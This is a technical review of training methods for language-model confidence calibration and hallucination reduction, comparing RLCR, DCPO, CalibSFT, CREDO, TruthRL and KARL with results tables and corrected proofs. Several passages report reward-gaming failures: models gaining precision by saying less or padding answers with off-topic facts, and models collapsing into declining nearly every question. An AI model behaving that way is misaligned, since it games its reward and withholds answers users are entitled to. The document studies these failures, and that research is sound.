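RLCR needs a checker that can mark every training answer right or wrong, and the model learns to predict the checker's verdict. On HotpotQA, the answer had to match the reference text exactly. One question, with its evidence removed, was about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The RLCR model reasoned that he had appeared in French and Italian films and answered "French" with 40% confidence. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French", so this partly correct answer would fail an exact match. Under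 such a checker, the model's confidence partly reflects whether its wording will match the reference, which matters little to someone who wants to know the fact.

The method has the same limitation with longer texts. If a paragraph contains ten claims and eight are true, a single reward for the model's overall confidence can't teach it which two to doubt. All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and short answers or small programs that a checker could grade.

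The benefit also varies by task. When Puri and colleagues trained models to give a single answer, RLCR had a much lower ECE than RLVR on medical diagnosis (0.02 compared with 0.34) and on HotpotQA (0.13 compared with 0.48). On short programming tasks, its ECE was only slightly lower (0.53 compared with 0.56).

Even in Damani and colleagues' own experiments, RLCR improved Qwen3-8B less than Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR, and an AUROC of 0.58 with RLCR and 0.53 with RLVR. Wang and colleagues independently trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the same reward. This lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, and the model's confidence was still limited to a few high values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which right and wrong answers received the same few confidence values.

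## Why calibration rewards fall short and how later methods repair them

In several of the experiments above, RLCR lowered ECE without making a model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have since offered competing explanations. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull a model in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to models using only a few confidence levels before this training starts. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* traces it to having the model write its confidence as a number at all.

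### Rising confidence under ordinary training

Ma and colleagues first measured how ordinary RLVR affects calibration. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

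This confidence is calculated from token probabilities rather than stated by the model. The researchers say the PCE result is for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but the figures match their averages over five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives those averages before and after training for both kinds of confidence.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
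|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% / 60.4% | 0.311 / 0.248 | 0.312 / 0.362 | 0.796 / 0.749 |
| Stated number | 46.4% / 57.4% | 0.435 / 0.372 | 0.426 / 0.363 | 0.609 / 0.532 |

ECE fell for both kinds of confidence. PCE fell for stated confidence but rose to 0.362 for the other kind, which is the only one of the four error comparisons that shows harm. The lower AUROC is better evidence of harm, since rising accuracy can't explain it as easily.

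The PCE figures also conflict with their definition. PCE leaves out some of the terms that make up ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet after training PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The researchers may have divided by the number of overconfident answers instead of by all answers. If so, the answers in overconfident groups became more overconfident on average, but the figure doesn't show how many answers those groups contained.

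The published formula for token confidence multiplies the probabilities of every token in the response. This would give almost zero for a long solution, so the researchers presumably averaged over tokens. A value of 0.98 would then mean that the model assigned high probability to most of the tokens it wrote, which can happen even when its answer is wrong.

### Does the reward force a model to be overconfident?

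Ma and colleagues offer a proof that RLVR causes this narrowing. They state that any model that maximizes accuracy on a question must put all its probability on a single correct chain of thought, unless training also rewards variety.

Their appendix shows that this claim is too strong. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct chains, so a model that always writes the same correct chain earns 1, and so does a model that chooses evenly among ten correct chains. The reward therefore permits the model to collapse onto one chain but doesn't require it. The collapse more likely happens because the model samples some chains more often than others, so training reinforces those chains more often.

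Even after a complete collapse, the model would always be right on that question, so the overconfidence has to appear on other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a small change to a question barely changes the model's probabilities but can change whether its usual answer is right. The argument is plausible but informal, and it gives no estimate of how often such errors should occur.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

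Their other theoretical claim is that, in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse. For a response to one question, let z again mark whether it is right (1) or wrong (0), and let φ be the confidence in it. Let a be the average of z, which is the model's accuracy on the question, and let c be the average of φ. With squared error, the calibration objective is

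J = −(c − a)²

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. If the gradients of accuracy and J have a negative inner product, a step that improves one worsens the other. Ma and colleagues measure steps by how much they change the probabilities of the responses. In that geometry, for a model flexible enough to change each response's probability freely, the inner product of the gradients of a and c is the covariance of z and φ. They obtain

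−2(c − a) · Cov(z, φ)

which is negative when the model is overconfident (c > a) and tends to be more confident in its right responses.

The calculation in their appendix differentiates J only through the confidence c. But J also contains the accuracy a, and a step that improves accuracy changes a by definition. Including that term gives

2(c − a) · [Var(z) − Cov(z, φ)]

The variance of z is a(1 − a), and the covariance is a(1 − a) times the difference between the average confidence in right responses and in wrong ones. That difference can't exceed 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance. The inner product is therefore never negative in an overconfident model, which removes the conflict.

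Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and its average confidence is 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its overall confidence is 89%, the variance is 0.24 and the covariance is 0.024. The published formula gives about −0.02, and the complete one gives +0.21. Making right responses more common raises average confidence slightly but raises accuracy much more, so the gap between them shrinks.

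This correction doesn't rule out side effects from calibration rewards. The proof concerns the gap between average confidence and accuracy on a question, whereas RLCR scores each response separately. Separately from the proof, RLCR lost accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiments. It averaged 56.5% on the mathematics sets, about 4 points below GRPO when the model only had to answer (60.4%) and about 1 point below GRPO when the model also had to state its confidence (57.4%). On AIME 2024 the loss was 7 points, but that test has only 30 problems.

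RLCR's reward could cause a loss because the benefit of a right answer depends on the stated confidence. At confidence c, a right answer earns 2c points more than a wrong one, so the difference is 1.9 points at 95% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. Under ordinary RLVR, it is always 1 point. RLCR could therefore push less hard for right answers on problems that the model finds difficult. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would offset much of this effect when all the responses to a question state the same confidence.

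### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), keeps the two goals apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn the usual reward for correctness. The confidence earns a separate reward:

−|confidence − target|, where target = ½ · (group accuracy) + ½ · z

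Group accuracy is the share of correct answers among the eight responses the model samples for the question. Training computes a separate advantage for each reward and applies it only to the tokens that reward concerns, so a badly chosen confidence no longer penalizes the reasoning before it.

If two of the eight responses are right, the group accuracy is 0.25, and the target is 0.625 for the right responses and 0.125 for the wrong ones. Including group accuracy makes the target depend less on whether a single response happened to be right, and including z keeps the targets for right and wrong responses different.

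Ma and colleagues' proof that the model should state its true accuracy on average assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but their reward uses the absolute error, which isn't one. Suppose that a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which responses are wrong. The target confidence is 85% when the response is right and 35% when it's wrong. The model minimizes its average absolute error by stating the median target, 85%, which is higher than its 70% chance of being right. For a question that it gets right 30% of the time, it does best to state 15%.

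DCPO still worked fairly well. Averaged over the five mathematics sets, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as GRPO's 60.4%. RLCR's ECE was almost as low, at 0.139, so DCPO's advantage over RLCR was mostly in accuracy and discrimination. On AIME 2024, DCPO's AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.823 for RLCR. On three sets of programming problems, DCPO's average ECE was 0.175, compared with 0.287 for GRPO, again with no loss of accuracy.

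The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. With group accuracy as the only target, ECE rose to 0.209. With individual correctness as the only target, ECE was 0.138 but accuracy fell to 58.7%. Without separate rewards, ECE was 0.258 and accuracy was 57.3%. The researchers take this last result as evidence that the combined goals interfere with each other. But RLCR also combines them and had an ECE of only 0.139, so something else about the version without separate rewards must have contributed to its poor result.

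Two later studies, one by Wang and colleagues and the other *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR with the same methods. Each cell below gives average accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence. The test sets overlap but are not identical, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
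| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

RLCR reduced accuracy in two of the studies but not in Wang and colleagues'. DCPO never reduced accuracy, but in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* its ECE was no better than that of ordinary RLVR. The supposed trade-off between accuracy and calibration is evidently not a general conflict between the two goals but depends on details of the training.

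### Confidence levels that a model never tries

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each DeepScaleR training question from three released models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, before any calibration training. Stated confidence was below 50% in under 5% of each model's responses, and the same few high values appeared for both right and wrong answers.

Since reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model samples, a model that almost never states 20% rarely discovers that 20% would have earned more. To show how strong this effect is, Wang and colleagues treat the confidence as a choice among a fixed set of levels. Let πᵢ be the probability of stating level i, uᵢ the expected reward for that level, and J the average reward over all levels. The model computes each πᵢ from a score ηᵢ, and training changes that score in proportion to

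∂J / ∂ηᵢ = πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

The factor πᵢ makes the push towards a rare level weak even when that level is much better than the usual one. If one level has probability 1 − ε, the sizes of all the pushes add up to at most 2ε.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence in 98% of its responses and 20% in the other 2%. Its expected squared error is 0.72 when it states 95% and 0.16 when it states 20%, but the push towards 20% is only about 0.011. If the model used both levels equally often, the push would be 0.14, roughly 13 times as strong. In a group of eight responses, there is about an 85% chance that none would state 20%.

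The bound implies that learning is slow but not permanently blocked, because the push toward a better confidence level grows as the model uses that level more often. The experiments suggest that ordinary training runs are too short for this, or that the model settles on other levels first. In Wang and colleagues' runs with RLCR, DCPO and a third method, ECE on mathematics fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, while AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models had adjusted their average confidence but had become worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

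After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 90.8% of the problems in MATH-500 and 51.8% of those in MinervaMath. Its accuracy differed by 39.1 percentage points between the two test sets, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7 points.

### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each one with

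c* = ½ · q + ½ · z

where q is the share of the 50 responses that are right. This is the same mixture as DCPO's target, but the model now imitates the number instead of having to find it by trial and error. A right answer to a question that the model solves 20% of the time gets a confidence of 0.6, and a wrong answer to that question gets 0.1.

Because the weights are equal, a right answer always gets a target of at least 0.5 and a wrong one never gets more than 0.5. With more weight on q, a wrong answer to an easy question could get a higher target than a right answer to a hard one. In tests of five weights, equal weighting gave the best AUROC and Brier score on mathematics.

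Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses have the same outcome, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. They trained the model's reasoning on only the correct responses but its confidence on all of them, so it could learn to give wrong answers low confidence without learning the reasoning that led to them.

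They then applied five reinforcement learning methods, each with and without CalibSFT as a first stage. Three were RLCR, DCPO and Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method. The other two were CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before its answer, and C3RL, which uses whole-number scores from 0 to 9. All the training used mathematics problems. The table shows averages over eight mathematics sets and eight other sets, with the result without CalibSFT listed first.

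| Method | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 / 0.086 | 0.824 / 0.863 | 0.312 / 0.182 | 0.694 / 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 / 0.143 | 0.811 / 0.870 | 0.240 / 0.189 | 0.699 / 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 / 0.185 | 0.807 / 0.856 | 0.241 / 0.189 | 0.668 / 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 / 0.104 | 0.782 / 0.851 | 0.324 / 0.173 | 0.681 / 0.728 |
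| C3RL | 0.281 / 0.144 | 0.684 / 0.797 | 0.480 / 0.174 | 0.622 / 0.630 |

CalibSFT improved both measures for all five methods on both groups of tests. Repeating the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds gave similar results. With CalibSFT, the models also used far more confidence levels. On the non-mathematical sets, the spread of confidence was equivalent to using about 7 levels equally often after RLCR alone, and 73 with CalibSFT.

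The average ECE hides some cases where calibration got worse. On DROP, a reading test, DCPO alone was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.023, because its usual confidence happened to match its accuracy. Adding CalibSFT worsened ECE to 0.136 but improved AUROC from 0.593 to 0.759.

Accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.5 points on average. Almost all of the gain came from LiveBenchReasoning, a set of reasoning puzzles, and average accuracy on the other seven sets hardly changed. Ordinary RLVR had cut the original model's accuracy on LiveBenchReasoning from 52.9% to 29.3%, and CalibSFT recovered part of this loss for every method.

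### Computing the confidence instead of sampling it

CalibSFT widens the range of numbers that a model writes, but the model still has to sample a number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that sampling itself causes problems. If a model in the same situation writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70%. The reward also scores only the sampled number, without directly indicating that the number should have been a little lower.

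The proposed method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, the system reads the probabilities of both tokens and computes

c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

This number, c, can take any value between 0 and 1 and involves no randomness. It varies smoothly with the model's weights, so its gradient gives the direction and size of the change needed in training. The loss is the squared difference between c and the average of group accuracy and individual correctness, as in DCPO's target. The gradient still becomes small when c is very close to 0 or 1, but it no longer depends on the model sampling a better number.

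CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers. It gives more weight in training to responses whose outcome differs most from the predicted one, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on seven mathematics sets, from one training run per method.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
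| GRPO, average over digit probabilities | 71.7% | 0.170 | 0.886 |
| RLCR, stated number | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO, stated number | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| Two tokens, trained by reward only | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

In the second row, the researchers averaged over the digits the GRPO model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised AUROC by 0.066 without retraining, so the model's output probabilities evidently contained information about its errors that was missing from the single sampled number. ECE barely changed because the average still centred on the same high values.

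The two tokens fixed calibration only when trained with the direct gradient. When the researchers trained them through a reward instead, as other methods train a written number, ECE was 0.262. A separate predictor attached to an ordinary GRPO model had an ECE of 0.106, close to CREDO's, so good calibration doesn't require training the whole model for it. CREDO has a clearer advantage over that predictor in accuracy, and much of this seems to come from the extra weight on surprising outcomes. Without that weighting, accuracy was 72.1%.

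Finer confidence levels also help a system that declines uncertain questions. On the mathematics sets, CREDO offered 372 possible thresholds for declining, while DCPO offered only 22. When each method kept only the half of its answers in which it was most confident, CREDO was right on 98.6% of them and DCPO on 95.8%, averaged over three runs. However, users see CREDO's confidence only if the developer reads the token probabilities and displays the result.

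### Surprising outcomes and several answers at once

A related method changes how much a model learns from each response, without rewarding calibration. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model predict whether each of its attempts would succeed or fail, or say that it was uncertain, before a checker graded the attempt. They then gave extra weight in training to the attempts whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly.

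After ordinary training, 34.2% of the attempts at science questions that OLMo 3 7B predicted would succeed failed. The extra weight reduced this to 20.9% at its best setting. Giving the same total extra weight to random attempts left it at 33.3%, but giving extra weight to every failed attempt reduced it to 25.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from concentrating on failures, and less from singling out the ones the model had not predicted. This measure also improves with accuracy, because it equals the error rate for a model that always predicts success.

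Too much weight can defeat the purpose. On a task in which the model assisted a simulated user over several turns, the largest weight produced the lowest failure rate among predicted successes, 2.5%, but Zhang and colleagues found that the model had shifted towards predicting failure almost every time. A prediction of success, failure or uncertainty is also much coarser than a probability, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model that gave itself a 70% chance of success would succeed 70% of the time.

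The problem of unexplored confidence levels appears again when a model gives several answers at once. Puri and colleagues found that the confidences from their three-answer model tended to add up to 1. Exploration during reinforcement learning could in principle have corrected this tendency, but it did not. The method did better where the tendency matters less. On medical cases that can have several plausible diagnoses, the model named an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an RLCR model, and used about a third as many tokens. The ECE of its top answer was 0.01, but that answer was right less often, in 43% of cases compared with 55%.

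### From mathematics to recalled facts

Little of this evidence concerns facts a model has to recall. Ma and colleagues and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trained and tested only on mathematics and programming. Puri and colleagues' HotpotQA questions come with passages of text, and Zhang and colleagues used science questions and tasks with tools. The best evidence on recall comes from Wang and colleagues, whose non-mathematical tests include four sets of short factual questions. The next table covers three of these sets, with ECE and then AUROC in each cell. All the training used mathematics.

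| Version of Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | PopQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.369, 0.758 | 0.641, 0.749 | 0.718, 0.671 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 0.414, 0.760 | 0.720, 0.728 | 0.704, 0.658 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.152, 0.641 | 0.257, 0.643 | 0.301, 0.595 |
| DCPO | 0.239, 0.799 | 0.500, 0.770 | 0.570, 0.685 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.083, 0.826 | 0.280, 0.765 | 0.303, 0.709 |

Accuracy was about 55% on TriviaQA and 21% on PopQA for every version, so accuracy gains explain little of the difference in calibration scores on these datasets. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics made the model more overconfident on both without improving its recall, raising ECE by 0.045 on TriviaQA and 0.079 on PopQA. ECE fell slightly on WebQuestions, but accuracy there rose by 4 points.

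DCPO reversed this effect and improved on the original model by both measures. Adding CalibSFT cut the remaining ECE by about half or more but changed AUROC much less, with no improvement on PopQA. The first stage seems to have lowered the model's confidence on unfamiliar questions more than it helped the model judge which facts it knew. This is clearer with CalibSFT alone, which had low ECE on all three sets but a worse AUROC than the original model, because it had become less confident without becoming more selective.

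The lower confidence still helps someone who takes the model's percentages at face value, but it remains too high for obscure facts. On PopQA, the average stated confidence of the version with both stages was about 49%, more than twice its accuracy, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level.

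## Rewarding true statements and admissions of ignorance

A model's wrong answer about an obscure fact is still wrong when the model attaches 49% confidence to it. Developers can instead train a model to make fewer false statements by rewarding it for true claims or for saying "I don't know". The hallucination rate can then fall because the model gives more correct answers or because it answers fewer questions, and the rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

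### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Because no checker can mark a whole biography simply right or wrong, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore, an automatic method that splits an answer into checkable claims, searches the web for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The original program took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

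They first tested existing models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B's was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Precision is a poor reward on its own because a model can raise it by saying less. A model that states one safe fact scores 100%, while a model that states 50 facts and gets 48 right scores 96%. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, had the highest precision of all the models on the biography test, but it wrote an average of only 0.6 claims per biography.

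Chen and colleagues' reward therefore has three parts. If an answer contains T claims and F of them have support, the model receives

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · b

where b is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one written by the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

Even the first term gives some credit for detail, because of the added 1: a single true claim scores 0.5, and ten true claims score 0.91. Adding a claim raises this term on average only if the claim's chance of being right exceeds the term's current value, so when the term is already high, it rewards leaving out doubtful claims.

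The relevance term guards against true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows how Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed under different rewards. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged each model's answers against the starting model's.

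| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

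The version with the highest precision gave the worst answers because it padded them with loosely related facts. The researchers chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model, so their headline result comes from training without the separate detail term.

That model made 11.3 fewer unsupported claims per answer and 5.5 more supported ones. The supported share of all claims pooled together rose from 52% to 73%. The drop in unsupported claims alone would have raised it to 69%, so it accounts for most of the gain.

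Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with a tenth of the published training and found a much smaller improvement. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. The reward hardly rose during their run, so this is weak evidence about the full method. They also warn that true but irrelevant claims still earn reward, and such claims appeared in 36% of their model's biographies. But the untrained model made slightly more of them per biography (1.4 compared with 1.1), so training did not make that problem worse in their run.

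Other researchers change what the checker looks for. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question in advance, and *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a list of the information that a good answer should cover. Off-topic facts that aren't on the list earn nothing. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim, right or wrong. A claim with probability p of being right then adds p − ε on average, so ε acts as a threshold for answering that applies to each claim separately, and the model should include a claim only if p is greater than ε.

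### Right, wrong or unanswered

For short questions, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which is about the simplest reward that distinguishes ignorance from error. By the threshold formula given earlier, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 50%.

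They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. They also trained a version with a two-outcome reward, which penalized "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Setting and model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
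| No documents, two outcomes | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 43% |
| No documents, three outcomes | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
| With documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| With documents, two outcomes | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| With documents, three outcomes | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The shares of right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions add up to 100%, so any fall in wrong answers equals the combined change in the other two. Without documents, the three-outcome reward cut wrong answers by 28.2 percentage points. Unanswered questions rose by 29.6 points and right answers fell by 1.4, so the whole reduction came from answering less. With documents, wrong answers fell by 24.1 points, of which 7.8 came from more right answers and 16.3 from more unanswered questions. The model can learn to use documents better, but when it works from memory it can learn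 little except to be more cautious.

The caution was selective, though. The model without documents got 38.7% of all questions right, but would have got only about 26% right if it had chosen at random which 55% to answer. Compared with the two-outcome version, its share of right answers was about 4 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers was 41 points lower.

In the setting with documents, Wei and colleagues also varied the score for declining to answer. A score of −0.5 lowers the threshold to 25%, and a score of 0.5 raises it to 75%. Between the low and high thresholds, the share of unanswered questions rose from 15.4% to 33.7%, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%.

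### Raising the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) instead varied the penalty for a wrong answer and trained a separate model for each penalty. With a penalty of λ (a different λ from the weight on detail above), the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). The table shows Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions that mostly test recall. Each cell gives the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

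| Penalty | Threshold | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 88.5% / 11.4% / 0.1% | 50.1% / 49.9% / 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% / 6.3% / 6.1% | 31.9% / 21.9% / 46.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% / 6.1% / 8.2% | 15.9% / 5.2% / 78.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% / 5.2% / 13.0% | 6.3% / 0.9% / 92.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% / 2.8% / 34.4% | Almost all unanswered |

No penalty increased the number of right answers, so every reduction in errors came from answering fewer questions. In mathematics, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers by 5 points and right answers by less than 1 point. But on the medical questions, the same penalty reduced wrong answers by 28 points and right answers by 18 points.

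Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models declined the right questions by looking at how the model trained without a penalty did on the questions each cautious model usually declined. In mathematics, it correctly answered 33.6% of the questions declined at a penalty of 1, compared with 88.5% of all questions. The medical figures were closer, at 37.6% and 50.1%. The cautious medical model was apparently much worse at identifying questions it was likely to get wrong. It was also smaller, so the subject may not be the only reason. Declining still made sense at that penalty, because answers with a 37.6% chance of being right lose points on average.

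Stating the penalty in the prompt is no substitute for penalty training. Before that training, the medical model abstained on 6.6% of questions at a stated penalty of 1 and 5.9% at a stated penalty of 5. Eleven released models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never abstained on another set of medical questions, even at a penalty of 100. On graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

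### One threshold for every user

An answer from one of these models shows only that the model's confidence is above a single threshold, as with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. Calibrated numerical confidence would let each user choose a threshold after the model has answered.

In practice, numerical confidence doesn't yet achieve all of this. Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on the same mathematics problems and kept only the answers whose confidence exceeded the threshold for each penalty. At a penalty of 1, RLCR got 87.3% of the problems right and 7.4% wrong, close to the results of the model trained for that penalty. At a penalty of 10, RLCR got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, while the model trained for that penalty got 62.9% right with almost the same error rate. RLCR's results at thresholds of 67% and 83% were nearly identical, which means it hardly ever stated a confidence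 between them. This looks like the shortage of confidence levels that Wang and colleagues found.

A single model trained to follow whatever penalty the prompt states could replace the five separate models. When Mohamadi et al. tried this, abstention varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. He et al. had attributed a similar failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but Mohamadi et al. used a variant of GRPO without that division. He et al. also limited the rewards at high thresholds, and this change may have contributed more to their success than it seemed.

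A system can recover some of the lost detail by querying the separate models in order, from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first answer. On the mathematics problems, this gave 90.0% right answers with an average of 1.58 queries, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 samples. Which model answered also serves as a rough confidence level. For example, a user who rejects answers from the least cautious model would have 6.9% wrong answers instead of 10.0%.

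### When models stop answering

Three-outcome training can also make models decline too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with TruthRL's reward sometimes declined almost everything. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain wrong answers and refusals but no right answers. GRPO reinforces the refusals in these groups because they score above the group's average, so the model learns to decline before it has found the right answer. Learning stops once every response in a group is a refusal.

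The collapse isn't inevitable. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model with a penalty of 10 briefly declined 97% of the easy ones, but later declined only about 10%. A penalty of 20 did lead to complete abstention.

Gao and colleagues made the reward for declining to answer depend on the group of sampled responses. If any response in the group is right, declining loses 1 point, and if none is right, it earns 1 point. Training began with a stage that used an ordinary right-or-wrong reward for part of the data. The table shows the shares of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered after training on Natural Questions.

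| Training | Natural Questions | BioASQ (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 55.8% / 43.9% / 0.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0.0% | 66.0% / 34.0% / 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 39.0% / 4.0% / 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 57.7% / 9.5% / 32.8% |

Training with KARL produced more right answers than training with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the model trained with KARL answered an additional 13% of the questions, and about 60% of those answers were right. That is a reasonable tradeoff for many users. KARL's reward also penalizes declining to answer a question that the model gets right in only one of its samples, so it allows some guessing.

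*REIN* (2026) likewise rewards abstention only when no sampled chain is right, and has the model write a reflection before it answers. By its estimate, hallucination fell by 58–72% while the models still answered 86–91% of questions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses the collapse mathematically and proposes a fix close to RLCR, in which the model gives a numerical confidence instead of choosing whether to abstain.

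### Rewarding true facts inside the chain of thought

All the rewards so far depend on the final answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that chains of thought with only true facts more often end in right answers, which suggests rewarding the facts themselves. *KnowRL* (2025) splits the chain into small facts and checks each one against a knowledge base. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a right answer. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize unsupported steps but keep credit for valid partial reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) cuts the chain at an unfaithful step and has the model continue from the sound part.

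Checking every sentence with another language model is slow, so *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how often a sentence's subject and object occur close together in Wikipedia. A small model picks out the subject and object, and an index supplies the count. The sentence gets a reward of 0.1 if the count is at least 20, −0.2 if it is zero, and a value in between for other counts. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 81% of those with a count of at least 20 were true, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero.

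The count ignores how the subject and object are related. "Einstein was born in Berlin" would probably score well because Einstein lived there for years, even though he was born in Ulm. A true sentence about an obscure person could lose points.

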